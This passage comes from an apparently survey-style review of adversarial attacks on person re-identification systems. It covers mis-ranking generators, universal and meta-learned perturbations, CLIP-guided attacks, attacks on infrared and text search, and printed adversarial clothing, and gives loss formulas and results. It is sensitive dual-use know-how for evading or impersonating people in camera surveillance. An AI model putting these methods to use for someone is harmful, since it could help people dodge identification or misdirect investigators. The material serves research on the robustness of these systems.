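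Bai and colleagues attacked several surrogates together by increasing the average of the distances the surrogates computed. Averaging helps because it shrinks the part of the gradient that is peculiar to each network. Suppose, for illustration, that this part varies randomly at each pixel with a standard deviation of 2, and that it is added to a part of size 1 that all networks share. An attack on one surrogate then moves about 69% of the pixels in the direction of the shared part. Averaging three surrogates reduces the standard deviation to 2/√3, or about 1.15, and raises the proportion to 81%. Pixels that move the wrong way cancel others, so the net effect grows from 38% to 61% of the maximum.

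In return, the attack is somewhat weaker on the surrogates. The three networks together still scored 5.90% on the images crafted against them, compared with about 1% or less when the attack targeted only one network.

HACNN and Mancs, which are more elaborate networks, resisted better. Both use attention, which gives some regions of the image more weight than others. Images crafted on the identity-loss ResNet-50 lowered HACNN from 75.28% to 37.98% mAP and Mancs from 82.50% to 30.90%. Even with all three identity-loss networks as surrogates, HACNN's mAP was still 30.45%. Bai and colleagues thought attention might be the reason but left the question open.

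Later results make attention an unlikely explanation. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked ten networks with full knowledge of each. HACNN's rank-1 accuracy fell from 90.6% to 0.9%, tied for the lowest of the ten, and they concluded that attention may do harm. In *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, Subramanyam (2023) found that the outcome depends on the choice of surrogate. On Duke images, an attack crafted on a ResNet-50 reduced HACNN's mAP from 63.2% to 43.12%, while the same attack crafted on AlignedReID, a network that also compares body parts one by one, reduced it to 5.40%.

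Subramanyam's two explanations are that ResNet-50 is a basic model and that HACNN consists of different building blocks. The building blocks are probably not the main cause. PCB, a network that embeds horizontal strips of the image separately, normally has a ResNet-50 at its base, yet a slightly fuller version of the attack crafted on PCB left HACNN with 3.97%. AlignedReID and PCB both process parts of the body separately, so an attack may have to damage the whole figure to fool them. That damage would also affect a network that relies on other regions.

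### A network that produces the changes

The iterated attacks compute new gradients for every image. Wang and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs its pixel changes in a single pass. The generator learns from thousands of images, which favours changes that work on images of people in general.

Their mis-ranking loss is the triplet loss turned around:

L = max(0, d_far − d_near + Δ).

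Here d_far is the squared distance from the altered image to the farthest image of anyone else in the batch, d_near is the squared distance to the nearest image of the same person, and Δ is a margin. If d_near is 0.3, d_far is 1.5 and Δ is 0.3, the loss is 1.5. The loss reaches zero only when d_near exceeds d_far by at least Δ, at which point every image of another person in the batch ranks above every image of the same person.

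Training also uses a misclassification loss, a penalty for visible distortion, and a second network trained to tell altered images from genuine ones. The mis-ranking loss causes most of the drop in accuracy. In a test where the attacker had full knowledge of AlignedReID and ε was 16, a generator trained with an ordinary misclassification loss reduced mAP to 23.8%. The mis-ranking loss alone reduced it to 5.1%, and combining it with a revised misclassification loss reduced it to 2.3%.

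Wang and colleagues then used AlignedReID, trained on Market-1501, as the surrogate for other targets.

| Target | Dataset of the target | Unaltered | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignedReID | CUHK03 | 59.6 | 6.0 | 90 |
| PCB | Market-1501 | 70.7 | 22.9 | 68 |
| HACNN | Market-1501 | 75.3 | 13.4 | 82 |
| PCB | CUHK03 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 83 |
| HACNN | CUHK03 | 47.6 | 4.6 | 90 |

*mAP and drop in per cent, with ε = 16.*

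PCB and HACNN lost more accuracy when both the architecture and the dataset were new than when only the architecture was, probably because models trained on the small CUHK03 dataset are easier to fool. In the opposite direction, with a generator trained on CUHK03 and a target trained on Market-1501, AlignedReID kept 28.2% mAP. Wang and colleagues write that attacks across datasets succeed almost as often as attacks with full knowledge of the network. With full knowledge, the attack cut AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 to 1.4%. Across datasets, rank-1 accuracy fell to 4.9% on CUHK03, which fits the claim, but was still 35.1% on MSMT17, which does not.

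The budget of ε = 16 is also large. In *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) reran the mis-ranking attack from Duke to Market-1501. At ε = 16, the attack reduced mAP to 10.3% for a ResNet-50 and 11.5% for PCB. At ε = 8, mAP was 28.2% and 48.1%, respectively.

### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern of pixel changes, δ, that the attacker adds to every image. The attacker optimises it once over a training set and needs no further computation for new images. Because the pattern cannot exploit the details of any one image, it may be weaker than a perturbation tailored to that image.

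MUAP, the attack by Ding and colleagues, updates only the perturbation δ, not the surrogate's parameters. Its objective targets the whole ranked list, whereas the metric attack of Bai and colleagues works on one pair of images at a time. A second term moves the altered image's gradients towards the distribution found in natural images, which is meant to make the attack less dependent on the surrogate's structure.

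*Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrained MUAP, which uses one fixed pattern, and the mis-ranking generator, which tailors its changes to each image, under equal conditions. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on Duke, with ε = 8. The generator did slightly better against new architectures trained on the same data, with a mean drop rate of 73.1% compared with 69.4% for MUAP. When the architecture and the dataset were both new, MUAP did better, with 48.1% compared with 43.8%. A generator can overfit to its surrogate and training images, and tailoring the changes to each image may make this worse.

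### Training against simulated targets

An attacker with several datasets or models can hold some back during training and test the attack on them as stand-ins for the unknown target. Meta-learning includes this test in every training step.

Yang and colleagues applied the idea to a universal perturbation. They group the training embeddings into 512 clusters, and their loss L pushes each altered image away from the centre of its own cluster and towards others. Each step starts with a trial update on real images:

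δ′ = clip( δ − α · sign(g) ).

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the real images, with momentum. They then measure how well the trial pattern δ′ works on a second dataset and update the original δ to reduce

L_real(δ) + L_second(δ′).

The second term penalizes a step that makes the pattern more effective on the real images but less effective on the second dataset, PersonX. PersonX contains computer-generated people whose pose, viewpoint, lighting and background can be varied.

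In these tests, the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, but they had learned from different datasets. The attack from Duke to Market-1501 gave the following results:

| Attack | ε | ResNet-50 | PCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| Mis-ranking generator | 8 | 28.2 | 48.1 |
| Earlier universal attack on image search | 8 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
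| Yang and colleagues | 16 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

*mAP in per cent.*

Meta-learning explains only a small part of this success. In a test from Duke to MSMT17, the ResNet-50 had an mAP of 42.3% on unaltered queries. The universal pattern reduced this to 5.6% without meta-learning or extra data, to 4.6% when the PersonX images were mixed into ordinary training, and to 3.5% when they were used for meta-learning. The attack was least effective on queries showing people partly hidden by objects, or people whose clothes appeared in different colours on different cameras.

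Subramanyam combined meta-learning with a generator, mostly at ε = 16. With Market-1501 as the training set and MSMT17 as the second dataset, meta-learning lowered the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Duke from 17.96% to 5.80%. It did not improve the transfer from ResNet-50 to HACNN, whose mAP was 42.75% without meta-learning and 43.12% with it. More data may not help if the surrogate relies on the wrong cues for a given target.

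Subramanyam also tried to make the generator less dependent on the surrogate by dimming the pixels that matter most to it. If g is the gradient at a pixel, the mask is

M = sigmoid(|g|),

and the generator receives the pixel value multiplied by 1 − M. The benefit was uneven. In tests on Market-1501 with a ResNet-50 as surrogate, the mask lowered the mAP of another network, MLFN, from 3.95% to 2.80%. In the transfer of AlignedReID from Market-1501 to Duke, adding the mask to meta-learning weakened the attack, and mAP rose from 4.69% to 7.70%. The formula may be part of the problem. The sigmoid of a non-negative number is at least 0.5, so every pixel loses at least half its value, and if most gradients are close to zero, the mask hardly distinguishes one pixel from another.

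One of Subramanyam's tests used no identity labels for either the surrogate or the attack. The attack, crafted on MSMT17 images, still lowered the OSNet network's mAP on Market-1501 from 82.6% to about 37%.

The Meta Transferable Generative Attack (MTGA), which Bian and colleagues published in 2024, varies the models as well as the data during training. Its three surrogate models, a ResNet-50, PCB and a vision transformer, were all trained on Duke, and its images come from Duke, CUHK03 and MSMT17. Each training round simulates five attacks. In each attack, the generator takes a trial step against one model with images from one dataset, and the updated generator is then tested on how well it fools a different model with images from another dataset. The average result over the five attacks determines the actual update.

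The attack loss is the negative distance between the altered image's embedding and the original's, as in the self-metric attack. MTGA adds two kinds of random variation when it tests the trial step. In 80% of cases it erases a fifth of the pixel changes, in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so that the generator cannot succeed by damaging a single region. It also changes the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values with a mean μ and a spread σ recorded during training. These statistics carry much of the imprint of the training dataset. MTGA mixes two sets of them,

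σ_mix = λσ_1 + (1 − λ)σ_2,

and does the same for μ, with a random λ that is usually near one half. The surrogate then behaves somewhat like a model trained on other data.

Bian and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested the attack on targets with new architectures and a new dataset. A plain generator with one surrogate had a mean drop rate of 40.2%. Adding the simulated attacks raised it to 64.5%, then erasing blocks to 66.7%, and finally mixing the statistics to 69.6%.

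They also tested six combinations of the three gaps. The last two datasets in the table, Market-1501 and VIPeR (a small, older dataset), were not used to train the attack.

| What is new | Targets trained on | Queries from | Unaltered | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Duke | Duke | 65.0 | 7.7 | 88.2 |
| Dataset | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 77.6 | 24.9 | 67.9 |
| Architecture and dataset | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 76.7 | 23.3 | 69.6 |
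| Architecture, mismatched queries | Market-1501 | Duke | 21.6 | 8.7 | 59.7 |
| Dataset, mismatched queries | Market-1501 | VIPeR | 38.0 | 21.0 | 44.7 |
| All three | Market-1501 | VIPeR | 38.0 | 18.5 | 51.3 |

*Average mAP and mean drop rate of MTGA in per cent, with ε = 8.*

New data reduced MTGA's effectiveness more than a new architecture did. The three surrogates differ in design but were all trained on Duke, so training exposed the generator to unfamiliar designs, but only the mixed statistics prepared it for models trained on other data. With all three gaps present, the combination closest to a purchased system running on its owner's cameras, the targets kept about half their accuracy.

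### The Attribute-aware Prompt Attack

The Attribute-aware Prompt Attack (AP-Attack), which Bian and colleagues published in October 2025, tries to change every item in a person's description, such as "red jacket, jeans, white trainers, backpack", at once. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings. One description template fits every re-ID image because they all show people, whereas ordinary image classifiers deal with many kinds of objects that have no common set of attributes.

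The template has five blanks, for the top, the lower garment, the hairstyle, the shoes and whatever the person carries. Five small inversion networks fill them in. Each takes CLIP's embedding v of the picture and produces a token S_i, a list of numbers that CLIP's text encoder accepts in place of a word. Training leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts the inversion networks until the completed sentence matches pictures of the right person better than pictures of others.

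This training scores only the sentence as a whole. It doesn't directly check that the shoe token describes shoes, so whether each token describes its intended attribute depends on how CLIP encodes the sentence. Bian and colleagues compared the tokens with a list of ordinary words, and in the examples they show, the closest words describe the person correctly. Most of these words change when the images are attacked.

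The second stage freezes the inversion networks and trains a generator. If S_i is the original token for an attribute and S_i′ is the token for the altered picture, the loss for that attribute is

L_i = max(0, ‖S_i′ − S_i^n‖ − ‖S_i′ − S_i‖ + α),

where S_i^n is the least similar token for the same attribute in the batch and α is a margin. For a man in a black coat, S_1^n might stand for a yellow T-shirt. The loss moves the altered picture's token away from the coat and towards the T-shirt. The full objective adds up the five attribute losses and a sixth of the same form, which uses the surrogate's embedding in place of a token. Once training is over, the attacker needs only the generator.

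With a ResNet-50 trained on Duke as the surrogate and ε = 8, AP-Attack reduced the average mAP of eight other architectures trained on Market-1501 from 76.7% to 21.2%, the mean drop rate of 72.4% in the worked example above. The same generator without CLIP had a drop rate of 40.3%. In the paper's supplementary material, Bian and colleagues also report how the result depends on the number of attributes.

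| Guidance in addition to the surrogate | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| CLIP embedding of the picture | 63.6 |
| One text embedding of the whole description | 66.2 |
| Tokens for top and lower garment | 60.8 |
| The same, plus hair | 62.0 |
| The same two, plus shoes | 62.6 |
| The same two, plus carried item | 63.1 |
| Top, lower garment, hair, shoes | 64.4 |
| Top, lower garment, hair, carried item | 67.2 |
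| All five | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from using CLIP at all. CLIP's embedding of the picture adds 23 points without any text, and the five tokens add another 9. With only two or three attributes, the tokens do worse than the picture embedding alone. They do better than the single text embedding only with the right four attributes or all five. This supports the idea that an attack transfers better when it damages the whole appearance.

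The wording of the template also matters. Six versions produced drop rates between 69.2% and 72.4%, and the main result comes from the best one. Bian and colleagues compared the versions in the same cross-model and cross-dataset test that produced the main result, so 72.4% is probably a slight overestimate.

AP-Attack works less well on people in clothes with a distinctive texture. In the failures shown in the supplement, the attack changed the colour but left the pattern recognisable, so the search returned people whose clothes had a similar texture but a different colour. Gong and colleagues had found that simpler metric attacks also mostly disturbed colours. Missing attributes mattered less. On a version of Duke in which objects hide part of every query person, the attack cut average mAP from 40.8% to 7.8%. The supplement also includes a small trial with 50 newly photographed pedestrians,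 which belongs with the evidence on deployed systems.

### Comparing the attacks on equal terms

The original papers use different budgets and targets, so their scores are not directly comparable. Bai and colleagues used ε = 5 and altered the gallery, Yang and colleagues used ε = 8, Wang and colleagues used ε = 16, and Subramanyam mostly used ε = 16. In two papers, Bian and colleagues retrained the older attacks with ε = 8 and altered queries. Their tables also include PDCL-Attack, a CLIP-based attack on image classifiers from 2024, and the pixel-changing part of a later universal attack by Yang and colleagues that can also alter colours.

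| Attack | Surrogates | New dataset | New architecture | Both | Both, mismatched queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later universal attack, pixel part | one | 93.5 | 24.6 | 22.3 | 13.9 |
| Mis-ranking | one | 68.7 | 73.1 | 43.8 | 35.5 |
| MUAP | one | 81.9 | 69.4 | 48.1 | 40.0 |
| PDCL-Attack | one, with CLIP | 88.3 | 70.8 | 49.5 | 36.2 |
| Mis-ranking | three | – | 85.2 | 59.1 | 43.7 |
| MUAP | three | – | 74.6 | 62.0 | 38.0 |
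| MTGA | three | – | 88.2 | 69.6 | 51.3 |
| AP-Attack | one, with CLIP-ReID | 89.9 | 89.4 | 72.4 | – |

*Mean drop rate in per cent. "New dataset" is the average over MSMT17, Market-1501 and CUHK03. Attacks with three surrogates also used pictures from three datasets.*

The later universal attack has the best score in the table when only the dataset is new and the worst when the architecture is new. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded in *Look Closer to Your Enemy*, from experiments with their own attack, that a model's structure matters more than its dataset. MTGA shows the opposite pattern, so neither a new dataset nor a new architecture is harder in general. The outcome depends on which kind of variety, in datasets or in architectures, the attack's training included.

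Adding surrogate models and training data helped about as much as improving the method. With three surrogates and three datasets instead of one of each, the 2020 mis-ranking attack gained 15 points in the "Both" column and MUAP gained 14. A version of MTGA trained on the same models and data without meta-learning reached 64.0%, so meta-learning added less than 6 points.

AP-Attack effectively had a second surrogate in the single-surrogate comparison, because its CLIP encoder is CLIP-ReID, a complete transformer-based re-ID model trained on Duke. Mis-ranking and MUAP had only the ResNet-50. AP-Attack does lead PDCL-Attack by the 22.9 points that Bian and colleagues report, but it leads MTGA by only 2.8 points. With its least effective template, it would be roughly level with MTGA, though it needs images from only one dataset and less than half the training time.

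In the "New architecture" column, surrogates and targets share their training data, as they did in the tests by Bai and colleagues. In the "Both" column, the training data differs too, and every attack does worse. But Duke and Market-1501 both show pedestrians on a university campus, so the gap may be smaller than it would be with a commercial system.

Two of the eight targets, TransReID and PAT, are transformers, and they were more resistant to attack than the six convolutional networks. In the "Both" setting, AP-Attack reduced average mAP by 79% for the convolutional networks and 56% for the transformers. The single-surrogate mis-ranking attack, which was trained without a transformer, reduced it by 52% for the convolutional networks and 22% for the transformers. MTGA and AP-Attack each used a transformer in training, so their results don't show how well they would work against a type of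 network that was absent from training.

Bian and colleagues separately tested a CLIP-ReID model trained on Market-1501. AP-Attack lowered its mAP from 89.6% to 32.7%, and MTGA, which doesn't use CLIP, lowered it to 46.8%. Although AP-Attack was trained with a Duke version of the same model, the correct person still came first in 40.8% of searches. The newest targets in these tests date from 2023, and none of the tests include FM-ReID or DRFormer.

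All these transfer scores concern evasion. *Look Closer to Your Enemy* also reports impersonation, but with knowledge of the target network. It mainly measures impersonation by how often altered images aimed at the same identity match each other, which ranged from 45.0% for TransReID to 78.6% for AlignedReID. These rates do not show that the altered images would match genuine photographs of the chosen person, as impersonation requires.

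## Attacks on infrared matching and text search

Some searches compare two different kinds of data. Visible-infrared re-ID matches colour photographs with infrared images, which many surveillance cameras record at night. Text-to-image re-ID is for searches without a photograph, where an operator sometimes has only a witness's description, such as a woman in a green raincoat with a black suitcase. *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this task as retrieving people from descriptions in ordinary language.

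Attackers who knew the model reduced both infrared matching and text search to roughly the accuracy of guessing, even though these systems might seem harder to fool because they can use only what the two kinds of data they compare have in common.

### One embedding space for two kinds of data

An infrared image has brightness but no colour. Near-infrared cameras record reflected infrared light, often from their own lamps, while thermal cameras record the heat that people and objects give off. A common design for visible-infrared re-ID has separate early layers for colour and infrared images, followed by shared layers. Training uses the losses described earlier, but compares images across the two types. If the anchor is a colour image of a woman, the positive can be an infrared image of her, and the network learns to place the two close together. Other systems first convert colour images to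 greyscale. Su, Li and Gong (2024) point out in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* that this wastes much of the information in the colour images.

Text search uses one encoder for images and another for sentences. CLIP, which Bian and colleagues used to craft AP-Attack, learned to align the two from captioned pictures. For a batch of matching pairs with image embeddings v_i and text embeddings t_i, the standard loss for image i is

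L_i = −log [ exp(v_i·t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i·t_j / τ) ],

where a small τ makes the loss concentrate on the wrong captions that come closest. This is the identity loss with captions in place of the classifier's weight vectors. To search, the system encodes the description and sorts the gallery by similarity to it.

Image matching and text search require embeddings with different properties, according to *Towards Resolving Optimization Conflicts Between Image- and Text-Based Person Re-Identification* (Kvanchiani and Mamedov, 2026). If a man has a backpack in one picture but not in another, image matching requires nearly the same embedding for both. For text search, the embedding has to reflect the backpack, because a description that mentions it fits only one of the pictures. Text search therefore depends heavily on visible attributes such as clothes and bags, which an attacker can target.

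### One perturbation for colour and infrared

A perturbation crafted on colour images may do little to infrared ones. Part of its effect may come from shifting colours, which infrared images don't have. Suppose an attack raises the red and blue values of a pixel by 8 and lowers the green value by 8. The usual formula for brightness is

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

so the pixel gets darker by only about 1.4. An attacker who converts the pattern to grey, to fit an infrared file with one value per pixel, keeps only this small change. Infrared images also pass through their own early layers, where different pixel changes may be the harmful ones.

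Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, optimise a single universal perturbation for both types of image. Their attack, CMPS, first calculates the average embedding, or centre, of each person's images, separately for each type. For colour images the loss is

L = max(0, d_stranger − d_own + 0.5),

where d_own is the distance from the altered image to the same person's infrared centre, and d_stranger is the distance to another person's centre, computed from grey images. This is the triplet loss turned around, as in the mis-ranking attack, but with distances measured across types of image.

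The attack updates the pattern on a batch of colour images, then adds the updated pattern to a batch of infrared images and updates it again with a similar loss. The running total of gradients carries over between the two types without fading. If changing a pixel value helps on colour images but hurts equally on infrared ones, the gradients roughly cancel, but if it helps on both, the value keeps moving until it reaches the limit of ε = 8. The attack also converts about a fifth of the training images to greyscale, which discourages patterns that depend on colour. Gong, Zhong and colleagues offer a proof that optimising for both types jointly is better than one after the other, but it assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

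The attacks altered the queries in three datasets. SYSU-MM01 has 22,258 colour and 11,909 near-infrared images from six campus cameras. RegDB has ten colour and ten thermal images of each of 412 people, and LLCM contains images taken in low light. The target networks were AGW and DDAG, two common baselines, and the newer DEEN.

| Dataset and network | Query | Unaltered | Metric attack | Universal colour attack, adapted | CMPS |
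|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYSU-MM01, AGW | colour | 47.65 | 19.24 | 3.27 | 1.41 |
| SYSU-MM01, AGW | infrared | 62.97 | 15.89 | 3.89 | 1.23 |
| RegDB, AGW | colour | 66.37 | 23.35 | 4.94 | 3.92 |
| RegDB, AGW | thermal | 65.90 | 18.57 | 4.86 | 3.46 |
| LLCM, DEEN | colour | 65.84 | 32.88 | 15.72 | 12.47 |
| LLCM, DEEN | infrared | 62.95 | 30.46 | 16.31 | 12.23 |

*mAP in per cent. The adapted attack optimises its pattern on one type of image and then fine-tunes it on the other.*

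On SYSU-MM01, CMPS reduced AGW's rank-1 accuracy from 47.5% to 1.1% for colour queries and from 54.2% to 1.3% for infrared queries. The test set contains 95 people, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. The two results are not comparable, because colour queries were matched against images from all cameras and infrared queries only against indoor ones. The paper describes the dataset's test queries as infrared images, so it is unclear how the colour queries were chosen.

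The metric attack left 19.24% mAP here but less than 1% in colour-only tests. The 19.24% reflects how Gong, Zhong and colleagues set up the metric attack more than it reflects the network's resistance to older methods. An attacker who tailors the change to each image could always choose the CMPS pattern, so the best tailored attack must do at least as much damage as CMPS. CMPS builds on an earlier universal attack on image search, which alone reduced AGW to 4.76% mAP on SYSU-MM01 and 6.87% on RegDB. The new parts lowered these scores to 1.23% and 3.46%.

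Attacks with smaller perturbation budgets also reduced accuracy. For colour queries on RegDB, AGW's rank-1 accuracy fell from 70.0% to 32.7% at ε = 2 and to 9.6% at ε = 4. The attacks were least effective on LLCM, but the DEEN network was tested only on that dataset, so either the images or the network could be the reason.

Transfer again depended on how much the target differed from the surrogate. A pattern crafted on AGW reduced DDAG to 3.41% mAP on SYSU-MM01, compared with 1.84% for a pattern crafted on DDAG itself. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CMPS on unfamiliar models and data in *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* and found mean drop rates of only 30.1% and 51.0%. Attacks crafted on colour images alone had lower rates, of 10% to 16%, though they used a different surrogate. Bian, Liu and colleagues also object that CMPS adds a three-channel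 pattern to infrared images, which have only one channel.

### A test with printed clothing

CMPS requires access to image files. In *Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks and Ranking Disruption for Visible-Infrared Person Re-identification*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) craft a separate universal perturbation for each type of image. Their scenario is an insider who edits a suspect's pictures to protect that person. Someone in the street can't edit the files, and a digital change to an infrared image has no obvious printed equivalent. Two inks that look different to the eye may reflect near-infrared light equally well, and ink barely changes the temperature that a thermal camera records. Yang, Liu and colleagues describe one physical attack that used small bulbs as extra heat sources, but it targeted infrared pedestrian detectors, not re-ID models.

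Su and colleagues avoid the problem by designing a pattern for the colour image only. A search between colour and infrared compares one image of each type, so altering either one can make it fail. Their method, Edge-Attack, targets outlines because they are visible in both types of image. A pre-trained network extracts edges at five levels of detail, and a generator produces a patch intended to make the edges in the colour image differ from those in the same person's infrared images. The generator needs no feedback from the target model.

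In digital tests on SYSU-MM01, the patches reduced AGW's mAP from 47.65% to 2.95%. Patches made without any edge maps reduced it only to 43.29%, so merely covering part of the clothing had little effect.

Su and colleagues then used the patches to make camouflage-style clothes for three people. They photographed the wearers indoors and outdoors, from different angles and distances, and used an AGW network trained on RegDB to search galleries of 20 people.

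| Search | Rank-1 without the clothes | Rank-1 with them | Rank-5 without | Rank-5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared query, colour gallery | 80–85 | 0 | 100 | 5–10 |
| Colour query, infrared gallery | 70–75 | 0 | 100 | 5–15 |

*Per cent, range over the three wearers.*

This appears to be the only physical test aimed at infrared re-ID, and each rate comes from only 20 trials. Zero successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Su and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary camouflage clothes. A colour photograph of someone in a strongly patterned outfit may already be hard to match with an infrared image, especially for a network trained on a different dataset, so part of the drop may not be due to the adversarial design. They also don't say whether their infrared camera was near-infrared or thermal. This matters if a person wears the same clothes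 day and night, because a near-infrared camera might pick up the pattern but a thermal camera probably would not.

### Attacking a search by description

In a text search the operator types the query, so the attacker has to alter the stored images. *R²TUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that takes a person's image and a false description, and changes the image's pixels so that the model matches it to that description. The untargeted form, a kind of evasion, succeeds if a search with the true description no longer finds the person, and the targeted form succeeds if a search with the false description finds them.

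The name stands for "reconstruction-residual based targeted and untargeted attack". One encoder processes the image, another processes the false description, and a series of layers mixes their outputs. The text has less influence at each successive layer, to preserve the person's overall appearance. A decoder then reconstructs an image from the mixture. The perturbation is the residual, which is the difference between this reconstruction and the original image.

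The perturbation still has to stay within ε = 8. The ordinary clip function has a gradient of zero beyond this limit, so the generator can't learn from pixel changes that exceed it. R²TUA uses a smooth version,

C(x) = ε·x / (ε²⁰ + x²⁰)^(1/20).

With ε = 8, a raw change of 4 stays at 4, and a raw change of 10 becomes 7.995. The gradient at 10 is small but not zero, at about 1% of its normal size. In the supplement to *R²TUA*, replacing the ordinary clip with this function raised the targeted attack's success rate from 79.5% to 89.4%.

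Training moves the altered image's embedding away from the true description's and towards the false one's. This alone may not fool two of the three target models, RaSa and APTM, because they recheck candidates with another network that processes the image and text together. R²TUA therefore also trains against this second stage, lowering its match probability for the true description and raising it for the false one. The third target, IRRA, uses only embeddings.

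Papernotes' summary *R²TUA* (2026) lists results against RaSa on three datasets of pedestrian images with written descriptions. The supplement gives the same attack figures for CUHK-PEDES.

| Dataset | True description, unaltered | True description, best earlier attack | True description, R²TUA | False description, AnyAttack | False description, R²TUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK-PEDES | 76.51 | 8.48 | 0.11 | 31.26 | 89.43 |
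| ICFG-PEDES | 65.28 | 7.15 | 0.15 | 34.09 | 68.48 |
| RSTPReid | 66.90 | 6.70 | 0.65 | 32.40 | 84.60 |

*Rank-1 accuracy in per cent. A successful attack has low values for the true description and high values for the false one.*

On CUHK-PEDES, the false descriptions scored 89.43% on the altered images, higher than the 76.51% that the true descriptions scored on the unaltered ones. This is because the attack optimises each image to fit its false description, while a true description is just one annotator's wording.

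The best earlier evasion attack on RSTPReid, MetaAttack, was designed to attack image-to-image matching, yet it reduced rank-1 accuracy in text search from 66.90% to 6.70%. For evasion, the table therefore doesn't support Papernotes' claim that ordinary re-ID attacks fail against text search because they don't target attributes. The larger advance is in the targeted attack, where R²TUA scored two to three times as high as AnyAttack, a method for general image-text models.

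Text also makes impersonation easier in that R²TUA needs only a sentence, while the impersonation attacks on image matching need a photograph of the person to be matched. But a sentence describes a kind of appearance rather than a particular person. The altered picture still looks normal at ε = 8, so an operator who searches for a man in a yellow coat and gets a man in a black one can see the mistake. Evasion is harder to notice because the missing person is far down the list.

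The attack was much weaker on a model it was not crafted against. In a test reported in the supplement, Wang, Lu and colleagues trained R²TUA on APTM and used it against a RaSa model trained on images with random noise. Rank-1 accuracy for the true descriptions fell from 75.82% to 21.82%, rather than to near zero, and the false descriptions succeeded in 24.76% of searches. The noise in RaSa's training may account for some of the difference from the main results, but an attacker who has to guess which text-search model a camera network uses should expect results closer to these.

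## Patterns worn or pasted on clothing

A pattern printed on clothing normally appears in every picture of the wearer, which should make that person easier to find. For example, a man in a shirt with a large yellow sun on it stands out in a gallery of people in plain shirts, whichever cameras took the pictures.

A simple model shows when a pattern can still help its wearer. Suppose that each picture's embedding is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 1 that comes from the person and one of length b that comes from the pattern. For two pictures from different cameras, let c be the cosine between the person parts and ρ the cosine between the pattern parts. The cosine between the complete embeddings is then

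(c + b²ρ) / (1 + b²).

With c = 0.8 and b = 1, the cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.9 if the pattern affects both embeddings in the same way (ρ = 1), as one would expect with the yellow sun. It falls to 0.4 if the pattern's effects in the two pictures are unrelated (ρ = 0). The pattern helps its wearer only if ρ is smaller than c, meaning that its effect on the embedding varies more from camera to camera than the person's own appearance does.

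The difficulty disappears when only one of the two pictures shows the pattern. The cosine is then c/√(1 + b²), or 0.57 in the example, and any pattern that strongly affects the embedding lowers it.

### A print that changes with the camera

The first physical attack on re-ID came from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*. Their method exploits the differences between cameras. Each camera has its own height, angle, light and colours, and a re-ID network learns from its training images to disregard what these do to ordinary clothes. The training images can't include every possible print, though, so there may be prints whose effect on the embedding changes sharply with the angle or the light. The method searches for such a print by solving

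minimise Σ f(x_i′, x_j′) over all pairs of different cameras i and j.

Here x_i′ is a picture of the wearer from camera i with the pattern pasted in, and f is the network's similarity score. The method warps the pattern to fit each camera's perspective, so all the pictures show the same print from different angles. In terms of the simple model, the optimisation lowers ρ.

The attacker needs white-box access to the network and photographs of the wearer from the position of every camera. Wang and colleagues suggest taking these photographs in advance with hidden cameras placed next to the real ones. The attacker doesn't need to know which picture an operator will search with or what the gallery contains.

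A print optimised for one spot in front of a camera may stop working a few steps away. Wang and colleagues therefore photograph the wearer at many distances and angles and add shifted and resized copies. They then optimise the pattern on three pictures at a time, where x_o and x_+ come from one camera and x_− comes from another:

minimise f(x_o′, x_−′) − β·f(x_o′, x_+′).

The term with β rewards similarity between pictures from the same camera, so that the print has a consistent effect wherever the wearer stands in that camera's view. This may also make the wearer easier to find in a single camera's footage. Standard tests can't show whether it does, because they exclude same-camera matches.

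For impersonation, the method adds a photograph t of the target:

maximise f(x_o′, t) + λ₁·f(x_o′, x_+′) − λ₂·f(x_o′, x_−′).

This requires pictures of the wearer to resemble the target but not to resemble pictures of the wearer from other cameras. The two requirements conflict somewhat, because embeddings close to the target's are also close to each other. If two embeddings each have a cosine of s with the target's, the cosine between them is at least 2s² − 1. At s = 0.9, this minimum is 0.62. The printed patterns reached an average similarity of 0.76 to their targets. If these scores are cosines, the minimum was only 0.16, so the conflict was mild in practice.

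The rest of the method prepares the pattern for cloth and real cameras. A smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring pixels similar in colour, because fine speckle would blur at a distance and larger areas of colour look more like ordinary decoration. During optimisation, the method randomly blurs the pictures and changes their brightness, which favours patterns that survive such changes. It avoids very bright and saturated colours, which are hard to print, and gives the pattern the outline of a logo or graffiti. There is no perturbation budget within that outline, so the pattern can change the pixels as much as necessary.

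### Five wearers and three cameras

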